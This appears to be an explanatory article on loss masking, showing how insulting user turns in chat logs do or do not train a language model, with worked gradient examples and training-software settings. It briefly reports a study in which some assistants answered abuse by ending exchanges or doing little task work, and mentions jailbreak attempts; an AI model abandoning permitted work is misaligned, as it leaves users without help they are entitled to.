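# Loss masking and which conversation tokens train a language model

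## How a conversation becomes training data

A language model is a program that reads text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which developers train partly on conversations, some written for the purpose and some logged from real use. The model has to predict some of the words in a training conversation, and training adjusts it based on its mistakes. It only reads the other words, because the developer has left them out of the score. This is called loss masking. If a user insults an assistant and the log ends up in a training set, what a later model can learn from the insult depends heavily on whether it has to predict the insult or only reads it.

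### Predicting the next token

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The online textbook chapter *Supervised fine-tuning* follows a recipe by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to train a small chat model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. At every position in a text, the model outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary, and together these numbers determine the probability of each token coming next. It computes them using about 1.9 billion weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model doesn't have access to its training texts once training ends, so anything it retains from them must be stored in the weights.

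A training text supplies its own right answers. The model reads the tokens so far, which are its context, and assigns a probability to the token that in fact came next. The loss is the penalty for that prediction: minus the logarithm of the probability. It lies close to zero when the model was nearly certain of the right token and grows large when the model had rated that token unlikely. For a text of T tokens, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used piece of training software, gives the total as

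$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights, y_t for the token at position t, and y_{<t} for all the tokens before it. Each token therefore does two jobs. At its own position it is the right answer, and at every later position it is part of the context. A token whose prediction counts towards the loss is an imitation target, because training makes the model more likely to produce that token in that context. A developer can cancel the first job and keep the second.

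The gradient measures how changing each weight would affect the loss. The training software uses it to adjust the weights by a small step that should lower the loss, then repeats this on new text. In the early training stages of the model in *Supervised fine-tuning*, each step averages the loss over 524,288 tokens. One insult in one log is a tiny part of such a step, so any effect on a later model has to come from many similar records or from a stage that uses far fewer tokens per step.

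### Turns, markers and an invented exchange

Logs usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: user, assistant, or system (for standing instructions on how the model should behave). A chat template turns this list into one token sequence by inserting markers that show who is speaking. The result, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses, is "still just a sequence of tokens", and the model continues it as it would any other text. Developers choose their own markers, and a model performs far worse when it receives the wrong ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models built on the same base, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a marker on either side of the user's message, while Zephyr-7B puts the speaker's role in front of every message.

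The markers also indicate whose turn it is. Hugging Face warns that if a sequence ends after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A chat model is not technically limited to writing the assistant's turns. How well it writes the user's turns depends on what its developers trained it to predict.

In an invented exchange, a user whose program still fails after several attempts writes "You useless thing", and the assistant answers "Fixing it now". Suppose that each word is one token, though real software might split them differently. The reply also ends with a token that marks the close of the assistant's turn, because the model has to learn when to stop as well as what to write. Leaving other markers aside, the exchange has three user tokens and four assistant tokens. The model has "You" in its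 context when it predicts "useless", and the whole insult in its context when it predicts each assistant token, from "Fixing" to the closing marker.

The user's message is a hostile turn, meaning one that insults, threatens or abuses the assistant. The wording is invented but realistic. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, give "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake" as a paraphrased example of what their word lists catch. They searched 777,453 English conversations that people held with 25 models between April and August 2023 and, after correcting for false alarms, estimated that 0.90% of user turns mistreated the assistant. This figure may not reflect ordinary use, because most of these people had come to a public testing site to probe and compare models. About half of the word lists' genuine hits were attempts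 to coerce the model or press it for sexual content, so hostile turns as defined here are probably rarer than 0.90%. However, the detectors also miss some mistreatment, and a human check of 29 turns that neither detector had flagged found four cases.

Developers can also keep such conversations out of training altogether. Zeng and colleagues recommend screening the opening turns of conversations as an efficient filter, because jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its restrictions, are concentrated there. Insults and threats become more common as frustration builds up, rising from 0.84% of opening turns to 1.25% of twelfth turns by a count using uncorrected word lists. A filter that checks only opening turns will therefore miss some of them.

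### The stages of training

An exchange like this one may be used at any of several stages of training. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, which minimises the next-token loss over very large collections of text, much of it scraped from the web. Midtraining minimises the same loss on a smaller and more selected mixture, which may include conversations already in a chat template. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, minimises the loss on example conversations, usually counting only the assistant's words, so that the model answers as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of imitating fixed text, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected score. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, uses the term "post-training" for the fine-tuning that follows pretraining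 and describes it as drawing on "human-curated datasets or scoring", which correspond roughly to SFT and reinforcement learning respectively.

The small model in *Supervised fine-tuning* went through about 850,000 conversations (some 425 million tokens) in midtraining, but only about 22,000 (ten million tokens) in SFT, which took well under 1% of the total training time. Each SFT step scored between 4,000 and 18,000 tokens, compared with half a million in the earlier stages, so a single conversation has much more influence on its training step.

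During pretraining and midtraining, the chapter's software packs texts end to end into sequences of 2,048 tokens and cuts them wherever a sequence fills up. A reply can therefore start a sequence without the message it answers. Conversations average around 500 tokens, so this happens to a minority of them, but in those cases the model would learn to write "Fixing it now" without the insult in its context. In SFT, each sequence holds one complete conversation, and the software fills the leftover space with dummy tokens that it excludes from the loss.

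### The concern about later models

Some people who build AI systems worry that records of how humans treat these systems will shape later ones. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who works on the character of its model Claude, raised this concern in an interview on the technology podcast Hard Fork (*Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI? + Amanda Askell Explains Claude's New Constitution*, 2026). She said that if she were a model reading today's internet, she might think "I don't feel that loved or something" and feel judged whenever she made mistakes.

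Askell had gone into more detail a few weeks earlier in a question-and-answer video, summarised in TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare* (2025). She thought newer Claude models seemed less secure than the older Claude Opus 3. She has seen models fall into "criticism spirals" when they talk to one another, almost as if they expected the user to be negative. The summary links this to what Claude learns from conversations and from online discussion of model updates. She also said that "every future model is going to learn how we answered" the question of how people should treat systems that might be able to suffer.

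Askell reports impressions and guesses that they have two sources, conversations with models and public talk about models. Training may handle these differently. TeamDay goes further in its own commentary, claiming that future models will learn from every dismissive comment. That claim is too strong, because whether a model learns from a comment depends on whether the comment reaches a training set and whether the model is trained to predict it or only receives it as context.

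Kyle Fish, who researches AI welfare at Anthropic, argued in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that measures taken for the sake of today's models are valuable as "credible demonstrations to future models" that people take model welfare seriously. He values them for safety reasons as well as welfare ones. Such a demonstration can only work on a later model that learns of it. The model could learn of it from its training data, which would store the information in its weights, or someone could put a record of it in the model's context after training, which would leave the weights unchanged.

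Fish treats it as an open question whether current models have experiences at all, but an insult could leave a trace in a later model's weights even if no system ever minded it. If systems do have experiences, an insult that nobody logs could harm the system that received it and leave no trace.

### Three things that "shaping the weights" can mean

Claims about abuse and training tend to run together three effects that can occur separately.

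The most literal effect is that the model learns to produce the abuse. After training, it gives a higher probability to "useless" after "You" in a user's turn, and perhaps elsewhere. This would show if someone asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation, or if insults appeared in its own replies, which would be much more troubling.

A model can also learn how to respond to abuse. Training then changes the probability of "Fixing it now", or of some other reply, when the insult is in the context. Current assistants respond very differently. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in 48 conversations each, in which a user with a harmless request became frustrated, then insulting, then persistently abusive over five turns. At the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro closed the exchange without offering a way to resume it in 24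 of the 48 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15. Claude Fable 5 never did and always said it was still available, but only 7 of its replies contained work on the task, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5. Under the study's rules, "Fixing it now" would probably count as staying available but not as work, because it contains no fix. Three other models labelled the replies, and they agreed with human coders more on outright closures than on softer kinds of withdrawal.

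These differences show that language models don't all respond to abuse in the same way, but they don't establish why. Guey and colleagues supplied no system message and reached the models through OpenRouter, a third-party gateway to many companies' models. Hidden instructions from a provider or from OpenRouter could still account for part of the gap, as could training that never involved a hostile turn.

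The last effect is that the model learns facts about how people treat AI systems. If asked, it could then say that users often insult assistants, or describe what they tend to say. It could learn this from conversation logs, or from a newspaper article about people abusing chatbots, even if the article contains no insults. Most of what Askell describes is this effect, though a model that expects hostility may also answer differently, which involves the second effect. According to TeamDay, she described the material about being an AI as a "tiny sliver" of what models train on, much of it negative, often science fiction and always out of date. If so, records of how people treat real systems might influence a model more than their share of the text suggests, but Askell was not reporting a measurement.

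Each effect needs its own test. To test for the first, a researcher measures the probability the model assigns to the user's words. For the second, the researcher compares the probability of the same reply after an insult and after a polite message. For the third, the researcher asks the model questions with no hostile turn in the context. A model could show any one of these effects without the other two. For example, it might correctly report that people call chatbots useless, but have no particular tendency to write those words or to answer them in any special way.

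## How the loss is limited to the assistant's words

In an invented exchange, a user writes "You useless thing" and the assistant answers "Fixing it now". A developer who uses this log for SFT usually wants the model to learn the answer and not the insult. The developer keeps the insult in the sequence, because without it the model would learn to say "Fixing it now" in reply to nothing. To exclude the insult from the loss, the developer adds a loss mask, a list with a one for every token whose prediction counts toward the loss and a zero for every other token.

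### The masked loss

If m_t is the mask's entry for the token at position t, the loss for a conversation is

$$L = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

where x_t is the token itself. The top line adds up the penalties of the tokens marked one, and the bottom line counts those tokens, so L is the average penalty per scored token. The user's tokens drop out of both lines but remain in x_1 … x_{t−1}, the context for every later prediction. Setting every m_t to one turns the formula back into full-sequence loss.

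A model makes each prediction one place early. Once it has read "thing", it outputs probabilities for whatever follows "thing", which is "Fixing". Training software therefore compares the output at each position with the token at the next position, and the mask has to follow the token that the model predicts, not the token it has just read. The output at "thing" counts towards the loss even though "thing" is the user's word. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which describes a new model design, makes this visible by writing the mask as m_{t+1} beside the prediction made at position t. It is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, the fine-tuning manual for the company's open model Nemotron 3 Nano, explains the rule correctly in words, but its diagram shifts the mask in the wrong direction and loses the start of the reply. (A slip in a diagram doesn't mean that the software has the same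 fault.)

In practice, the mask is often a special label. The software copies the token sequence as the list of right answers, then replaces every answer it should not score with −100, a number that no real token has as its ID. PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, skips any position with this label. As the textbook author Sebastian Raschka explains, PyTorch leaves skipped positions out of both the sum and the count, which matches the formula above. For the invented exchange, the labels are −100 three times, then "Fixing", "it", "now" and the closing token. The model's input is a separate list that still contains the insult.

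### What the mask does to a prediction

Write z_{t,k} for the score, meaning the number that the model outputs for vocabulary token k when it predicts position t, and p_{t,k} for the resulting probability. The gradient of the loss on that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t,k}} = \frac{m_t}{\sum_s m_s}\left(p_{t,k} - \mathbf{1}[k = x_t]\right)$$

where the last term is one for the right token and zero for all the others. At a scored position, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, divided by the number of scored tokens. Training steps against it, so the right token's score goes up, by more if the model had rated it unlikely, and every other token's score goes down in proportion to its probability. At a masked position m_t is zero, and so is the gradient on every score.

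Hugging Face's training software, TRL, now drops the ignored positions by default before it computes any scores, so the model never makes a prediction for "useless." The insult adds no loss of its own, but the loss on the reply still sends a gradient back through the model's processing of the insult.

Suppose the model gives the seven tokens the following probabilities, using natural logarithms for the penalties.

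| Token | Probability p | Penalty (−log p) | Upward push on its score (1 − p) | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.95 | 0 |
| useless | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.99 | 0 |
| thing | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fixing | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 1 |
| it | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 | 1 |
| now | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (closing token) | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 1 |

The four reply tokens have a total penalty of 2.408, so the masked loss is 2.408 / 4 = 0.602. With full-sequence loss, the total is 12.311 over seven tokens, an average of 1.759. The three insult tokens account for 9.904 of that total, or about 80%.

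The insult wouldn't necessarily cause 80% of the change in the model, because a token's gradient is not proportional to its loss. The loss on "useless" is twice the loss on "thing", but the gradient for its score is only a tenth larger. Adding up the sizes of the gradients for the right tokens' scores gives 2.84 for the insult and 1.55 for the reply, so the insult's share by this measure is about 65%. This is still not its share of the change in the weights, because all the predictions use the same weights, and the changes from different tokens can reinforce one another or cancel out.

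The mask also raises each reply token's weight from a seventh in the full-sequence loss to a quarter in the masked loss, a factor of 1.75. In real training, developers average the loss over many conversations at once, and they do so in different ways. NVIDIA averages over all the scored tokens in a batch, so each one counts equally. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* averages within each conversation first, so a token in a four-token reply counts a hundred times as much as one in a 400-token reply. If assistants tend to answer abuse curtly, the second method gives those answers more influence than the first would.

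### Which of the assistant's words count

Developers who train only on the assistant's words still have several decisions to make when a conversation has more than one reply. Raschka distinguishes examples in which every assistant message is meant to be imitated from examples in which the earlier messages only lead up to the last one. A developer can compute the loss on every assistant turn in the first case and on only the final turn in the second.

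Some developers publish recipes that score only the final turn. *Rendering*, part of the manual for AI company Thinking Machines' training service Tinker, shows a conversation with two assistant messages in which the software scores only the second message and the token that ends it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains a model to restore blanked-out tokens. It blanks tokens throughout the conversation, including the user's, but scores only the restored tokens in the final reply and among the end-of-text tokens after it.

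*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of open models, used the same restriction for the narrower purpose of teaching the model to follow a standing instruction, such as acting as Napoleon, throughout a conversation. The developers generated replies with the instruction attached to every user message, then removed it from all but the first. The earlier replies in the training examples no longer fitted the instruction, so the developers set the loss to zero on everything before the last turn, including the assistant's messages.

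The choice of which assistant turns to score matters a good deal when a conversation contains hostile turns. Suppose a user insults the assistant in the second turn of a six-turn conversation, and the assistant grovels. If the developer scores every assistant turn, the model learns to grovel after an insult. If the developer scores only the last turn, the insult and the grovelling are both context, and the model learns how an assistant writes later in a conversation that contains them. A developer can also split a conversation into several examples that each end with a different reply, so that each reply is the last turn in one example. When conversations contain reasoning text, the working that a model writes out before its answer, NVIDIA splits them at each user turn and drops the reasoning from earlier turns.

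Many assistants also call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and the results are added to the conversation as text. Developers usually score the assistant's request to the tool and mask the result. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to work on images by writing code, scores the assistant's reasoning and tool calls and masks the user's and tool's tokens. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), on AI agents that act through physical devices, treats user messages, observations and tool results as context only. Masking tool results also excludes from the loss some hostile text that no user typed. For example, if an assistant fetches an angry customer's email, the email is a tool result, so it serves as context but the model isn't trained to predict it.

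The loss normally includes the token that closes the assistant's turn, but usually not the marker that opens it, because the application inserts that marker before the model starts writing. Raschka also describes a compromise in which the user's tokens get a small weight instead of zero. The −100 label can only exclude a token entirely, so a developer would have to compute each token's loss separately and then weight it.

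### How training software builds the mask

In version 1.12 of Hugging Face's TRL, whether the loss includes the user's words by default depends on how the training data is formatted. When conversations are stored as a list of messages, TRL includes the user's words unless the developer turns on `assistant_only_loss`. The `completion_only_loss` setting applies to examples that the developer has already divided into a prompt and a completion, and by default it leaves the prompt out of the loss.

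| How the developer stores the conversation | Setting | Does TRL score the user's words? |
|---|---|---|
| List of messages | Default | Yes |
| List of messages | `assistant_only_loss` on | No |
| Prompt and completion | Default | No, if they are all in the prompt |
| Prompt and completion | `completion_only_loss` off | Yes |

With the default settings, then, the same log can train a model to write "You useless thing" or not, depending on the file format.

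In a question on Hugging Face's forum, *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a developer described asking an AI model how to mask the user's questions. The model first recommended a tool that TRL had dropped, then another standard component that was supposed to do the masking when combined with `completion_only_loss`. The developer printed one training example and found 61 labels, none of them −100, so the loss included the system message, the question and all the markers along with the answer. A reply explained that this was expected. The data was a list of messages, which has no boundary between prompt and completion, and the component ignores only padding, the dummy tokens that fill up short sequences. The reply also warned that a developer who does divide the data properly can still undo the division with a formatting function that joins everything into one string.

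`assistant_only_loss` works only if the chat template encloses the assistant's words in a pair of keywords, which TRL uses to find the assistant's tokens in the finished sequence. Hugging Face adds the keywords automatically for model families it recognizes, such as Qwen3, and tells developers to check the template for others. An ordinary template produces tokens with no record of which ones to score, so Thinking Machines avoids chat templates in training. Tinker uses its own code, which returns a weight for every token alongside the sequence.

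A length limit can also remove replies from training, even if the mask includes them. By default, TRL keeps the first 1,024 tokens of a conversation and cuts the rest. Zeng and colleagues found that mistreatment becomes more common in later turns, so this limit would tend to remove some of the angriest parts of long conversations. If the cut falls between an insult and the reply to it, the insult stays in the sequence but the model isn't trained on the reply.

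### What developers report doing

Developers were masking the user's side of conversations well before the current generation of models. *Llama 2* states that its fine-tuning set the loss to zero on tokens from the user's prompt and trained only on the answers. The fine-tuning used 27,540 annotated examples and no data from Meta's users. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes a pair of Arabic-centred models, also reports computing the loss only on the answers, following an earlier model, Alpaca. It says this was done to avoid penalising short responses.

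*Compass* (2024) compared the two methods directly by fine-tuning one version of a model for South-east Asian languages on all tokens and another on the answer tokens only. It reports that the second version had a consistently lower training loss and performed better, and the developers kept it. The lower loss is weak evidence, because the two figures average over different tokens. In the invented exchange, the same predictions give a loss of 0.602 by one method and 1.759 by the other. The better performance is the evidence that matters, but *Compass* only conjectures about its cause, suggesting that the model can concentrate on learning to respond instead of learning what questions look like.

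Recent open recipes mostly follow the same rule. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which fine-tunes Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, the software applies the chat template to everything before the assistant's turn in each example and counts the resulting tokens. It labels those tokens −100 and keeps the real labels for the rest. The model therefore learns to predict its reasoning and final answer, "never the system prompt or user message". The paper's midtraining stage does not limit the loss in this way, so a developer's masking policy for SFT is weak evidence of how the same developer treats conversations earlier in training.

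How much text the mask removes depends on the data. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026), a paper on a small Arabic model, reports that 31.7 million of its 43.9 million fine-tuning tokens, or 72.1%, count towards the loss. The share would be much smaller for long requests with short answers. In Raschka's example, with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, about 95% of the terms in a full-sequence loss would come from the prompt.

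NVIDIA's recipe comes closest to the case that concerns people who worry about training on abusive conversations. It sets the loss mask to one for assistant tokens and zero for system and user tokens, because predicting users' questions "isn't useful for an assistant". Its general chat data consists of multi-turn responses from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of real people's conversations with chatbots, and people are sometimes rude to chatbots. The manual lists filters for malformed examples, repetition, inconsistent actions and political narratives, but none for abuse of the assistant. So some hostile turns probably reached the model's context during SFT, with the mask as the main thing that kept the model from being trained to imitate them.

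These recipes all come from developers who published their methods, and none describes how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google fine-tunes the assistants most people use. Those companies have the same reasons to mask the user's side, but that they do so is an inference from what open developers do.

### Where the user's words get through

Some leaks are simple mistakes. Typically, as in the forum case, developers forget the mask and train on the whole conversation, which is common even in AI alignment research. A subtler error is to misplace the mask by one token. If the loss starts one token too early, the model is also trained to predict "thing" from the user's message. If it starts one token too late, the model isn't trained to predict "Fixing" from the reply. Raschka warns that many programs shift the labels internally, so a developer who also shifts them by hand will cause one of these errors.

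He also advises against finding the assistant's turns by searching the text for the word "assistant", because the word can also appear inside a message, and is likely to in an abusive one. If a user writes "Worst assistant ever, try again" and the software starts computing the loss after the first match, the model is trained to imitate "ever, try again".

Rebuilding the mask from finished text creates similar problems. *Agentic RL* (2026), an article on training models that use tools, points out that a program that converts a whole conversation into tokens at the end has lost the boundaries between turns and must recover them from the role markers, which every chat template writes differently. The article recommends storing the tokens and their sources as they arrive, so that the software can build the mask as the conversation grows.

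The simplest way to catch most of these errors is to take a single batch and turn only its scored tokens back into text. For the invented exchange, the result should be "Fixing it now" and the closing token. If it begins with "You useless thing", the model is being trained to write the insult.

This check would not reveal a problem in a reply that quotes the user. Suppose the assistant had answered, "I'm sorry I've been useless. Fixing it now," repeating the user's word "useless." The mask sorts tokens only by who wrote them, so the software scores "useless" like any other word of the reply.

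Reasoning text makes this more likely, because a model that thinks through a request often restates it first. *Safety Mid-Training*, *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* and *Thinking with Programming Vision* all include the assistant's reasoning in the loss. If that reasoning contains the line "The user is angry and has called me a useless thing", the model is trained to imitate every word. It learns to describe being insulted, in the first person, even though the mask correctly excludes the original insult from the loss. An assistant can also write abuse on request, such as a rude customer's lines for a staff training exercise.

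A model probably learns something narrower from a quotation than it would from predicting the user's message, because it is trained to repeat or describe an insult it has just read rather than to produce one unprompted. The gradient on a quoted word may also be small. If the model already gives "useless" a probability of 0.9 because the word is in its context, the gradient on the word's score has size 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the user's original "useless" in an unmasked conversation. A phrase like "has called me" may have a larger gradient, since the model can't copy it from the user. A developer who wants to keep such lines out of the targets has to filter or rewrite the assistant's replies, because the mask is already correct to include them in the loss.

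## How a masked user turn still changes the weights

When the loss mask covers a user turn, gradients from the response still flow back into the model's internal representations of the prompt and into the weights that produced them, as Raschka points out, so the update depends on what the prompt contained. Papers on fine-tuning sometimes describe the mask as if it took the user's words out of training altogether. *Aegis* (2025), which trains models to trace errors in systems made of several AI agents, claims that scoring only the response avoids "interference from input prompt tokens". *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes gradients that pass "solely through the response tokens". Both are right that the prompt has no loss of its own.

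### The path from the reply to the insult

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers stored in the weights, and every layer revises the list. Information moves between positions through attention. At each position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value from the token's current numbers. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to average the values from the same positions.

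When the model predicts "Fixing" after "You useless thing", the average includes the value of "useless". The training software then works backwards from the loss on "Fixing" and calculates how a small change in each number along the way would have changed that loss. Those numbers include the value of "useless", its embedding, and the weights that turned the embedding into a value.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) derive this in *EKLAV* for reasoning text that they keep in a model's context but don't score. They write that masking a token "removes its direct loss but not its influence". *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) applies the same point to the reply. When a developer scores only some of the reply's tokens, the unscored ones still receive gradients from the scored tokens that come after them.

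The mask does block the gradient through the top layer's final output at "You", because that output is used only to predict "useless". But gradients from the reply still flow through the keys and values at "You" and through everything the lower layers computed there.

### A worked example with one attention head

The effect is easiest to see in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose it has a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values), reads only "useless" and "thing", and chooses between two possible next tokens, "Fixing" and "Thanks". Its attention is fixed at 0.6 on "useless" and 0.4 on "thing". Each embedding is one number, 1 for "useless" and 0 for "thing", and the model multiplies it by one weight, v = 2, to get the value. The output is

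$$o = v\,(0.6\,e_{\text{useless}} + 0.4\,e_{\text{thing}}) = 2\,(0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0) = 1.2$$

and the probability of "Fixing" is

$$p = \sigma(1.2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.2}} = 0.769$$

The log contains "Fixing", which is the only scored token. The gradient of its loss on the output is p − 1, or −0.2315. The rest follows from multiplying by how much each number contributed to the output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (p - 1)(0.6\,e_{\text{useless}} + 0.4\,e_{\text{thing}}) = -0.2315 \times 0.6 = -0.139$$

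$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{useless}}} = (p - 1) \times 0.6\,v = -0.2315 \times 1.2 = -0.278$$

Training steps against the gradient, so it raises both numbers. The embedding of "useless" changes even though the mask marks that word zero.

Now suppose that the user had written "wonderful" instead, with an embedding of −1, and that the assistant gave the same reply.

| | After "useless" | After "wonderful" |
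|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Probability of "Fixing" | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| Loss | 0.263 | 1.463 |
| Gradient on the value weight | −0.139 | +0.461 |
| Gradient on the word's embedding | −0.278 | −0.922 |

The same reply raises the value weight in one conversation and lowers it in the other. If a developer changed only the user's word and kept the same mask, training would produce a different model.

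This example holds attention fixed, but a real model also learns where to direct it. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) derives the gradient on the attention weights of a simplified model and finds that the input tokens are a factor in it. If attention could change in this example, the gradient on the match between query and key would be −0.111 for "useless" and +0.369 for "wonderful". Training would shift attention towards "useless" and away from "wonderful", because "useless" helped to predict "Fixing" and "wonderful" hindered that prediction.

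Singh and colleagues have evidence that unscored text also affects training in full-sized models. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B to rank tables by how well they answer a question, and scored only the final ranking. During training, one copy had another model's reasoning in its context and the other did not. Neither had the reasoning at test time, but the first copy scored an average of 5.5 points higher out of 100 on four sets of questions from outside the training data. The reasoning had affected the weights even though the model never had to predict it. That reasoning was written to help with the task, so an insult may not have an effect of similar size.

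### What the update trains

The probability of a whole exchange is the product of two parts:

$$p(\text{insult}, \text{reply}) = p(\text{insult}) \times p(\text{reply} \mid \text{insult})$$

The first part is how likely the model is to write the insult, and the second is how likely it is to give this reply with the insult in its context. Using the token probabilities assumed for the invented exchange in the previous section, p(insult) is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.00005, and p(reply | insult) is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.09. Full-sequence loss trains the model to raise both probabilities, while masked loss trains it to raise only p(reply | insult). The masked loss would have the same value if p(insult) were 0.5 instead of 0.00005.

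This is what the developers quoted at the start of this section have in mind when they recommend masking. The second of those papers says that masking sharpens the mapping from instruction to answer instead of "modelling the marginal distribution of the inputs", which here means p(insult). That is true of the training objective, but p(insult) may still move from 0.00005, because the model uses the same weights to predict users' words and its own. Some models also use the same embeddings to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a change to the embedding of "useless" also changes how likely the model is to write it. The masked loss doesn't directly train p(insult), however, so the probability may just as well fall as rise.

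What the model learns about insults therefore depends on how assistants in the logs answered them, compared with how they answered everyone else. Suppose the logs in the worked example pair "useless" with "Fixing" and "wonderful" with "Thanks". Both conversations then give a gradient of −0.139 on the value weight, so the weight grows and the model distinguishes more sharply between the two users. If the logs have "Fixing" after both words, the gradients add up to +0.322. With the embeddings and attention fixed, repeated steps move the value weight towards zero, where the user's word makes no difference to the reply. A larger model has other weights that can make "Fixing" likely in both cases, but it learns something similar about insults. It learns to treat rude and polite users alike if the assistant in the logs did so, and to react to abuse if that assistant became curt or apologetic under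 it.

### Effects on other conversations

An update from one conversation can also change replies in unrelated conversations. If training on the exchange with "useless" takes a single step of size 1 on the value weight alone, the weight rises from 2 to 2.139. The probability of "Fixing" after "useless" then rises from 0.769 to 0.783, as intended. But the probability of "Fixing" after "wonderful" falls from 0.231 to 0.217, even though "wonderful" wasn't in the training exchange.

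Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how learning one example influences a model's predictions on others. For one training step on prompt x with reply y, and a different prompt x′, their approach gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(\,\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x, y)$$

where π stands for the model's probabilities and η for the step size. G is the gradient on the scores for the training example. K measures how far the scores in the two contexts depend on the same weights, and in the same direction. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, applies it only to the first token of a reply, because longer replies need a sum over all their tokens.

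In the example, raising the value weight pushes the output up after "useless" and down after "wonderful", so K is 0.6 × (−0.6), or −0.36, and the effect on the second context is negative. If training can also adjust the embedding of "thing", which occurs in both contexts, that adds 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and brings K to 0.28. The same step then raises the probability of "Fixing" after "wonderful" to 0.245. Even in a model this small, the direction of the side effect depends on which weights the two conversations share, so it would be very hard to guess in a model with billions of weights.

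Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), measured such side effects in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Ren fine-tuned them on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies and tracked the probability of various other replies to 500 of the prompts. Replies taken from a different training prompt made no sense as answers, but they kept gaining probability throughout, more slowly than the correct replies. Ren's explanation is that learning a reply to one prompt makes a model somewhat more likely to give it after other prompts, particularly similar ones. If the same happens with abusive conversations, a model that learns to give hostile users a grovelling apology could also give one to users who are merely disappointed. The experiment did not look at hostile turns, and the models were small by current standards.

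Fine-tuning can have severe side effects. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food before fine-tuning on nutrition, and 10.7% afterwards. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) compared settings that taught a new task about equally well, and found that low learning rates (small steps) caused little forgetting, while aggressive ones could cause catastrophic forgetting. Developers can therefore partly control how much an unusual batch of conversations affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

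### Replies the model would have given anyway

Every gradient in the worked example contains the factor p − 1, the gap between the model's prediction and the logged reply. If the value weight had been 7.66 instead of 2, the probability of "Fixing" after "useless" would have been 0.99 and the gradient on that weight −0.006, about 1/23 of its earlier size. Ren's thesis describes gradients shrinking in the same way over a training run, as the model becomes confident of the replies it is learning. Even a viciously abusive conversation has almost no effect on the weights if the assistant said just what the new model would have said.

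The replies that change a model are the ones it rated unlikely. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied logged tokens that the model had rated unlikely while confident of a different token. When they excluded tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty from the loss, the damage to the model's general abilities nearly disappeared. If a model has learned to stay calm, a log in which the assistant insults the user back would probably contain many such tokens.

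The user's words affect how probable the model finds each token of the reply, and the model learns less from tokens it already expects. A curt "No." may be improbable after a polite request but quite likely after five insults, so the model would learn less from it after the insults. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is why an instruction that asks for a bad habit, placed in the context during training, can keep the habit from spreading. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from OpenAI, where models that could copy a secret code from the context barely memorised it. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) found that a model learned translation rules from unscored text only if its predictions got worse when the rules were missing.

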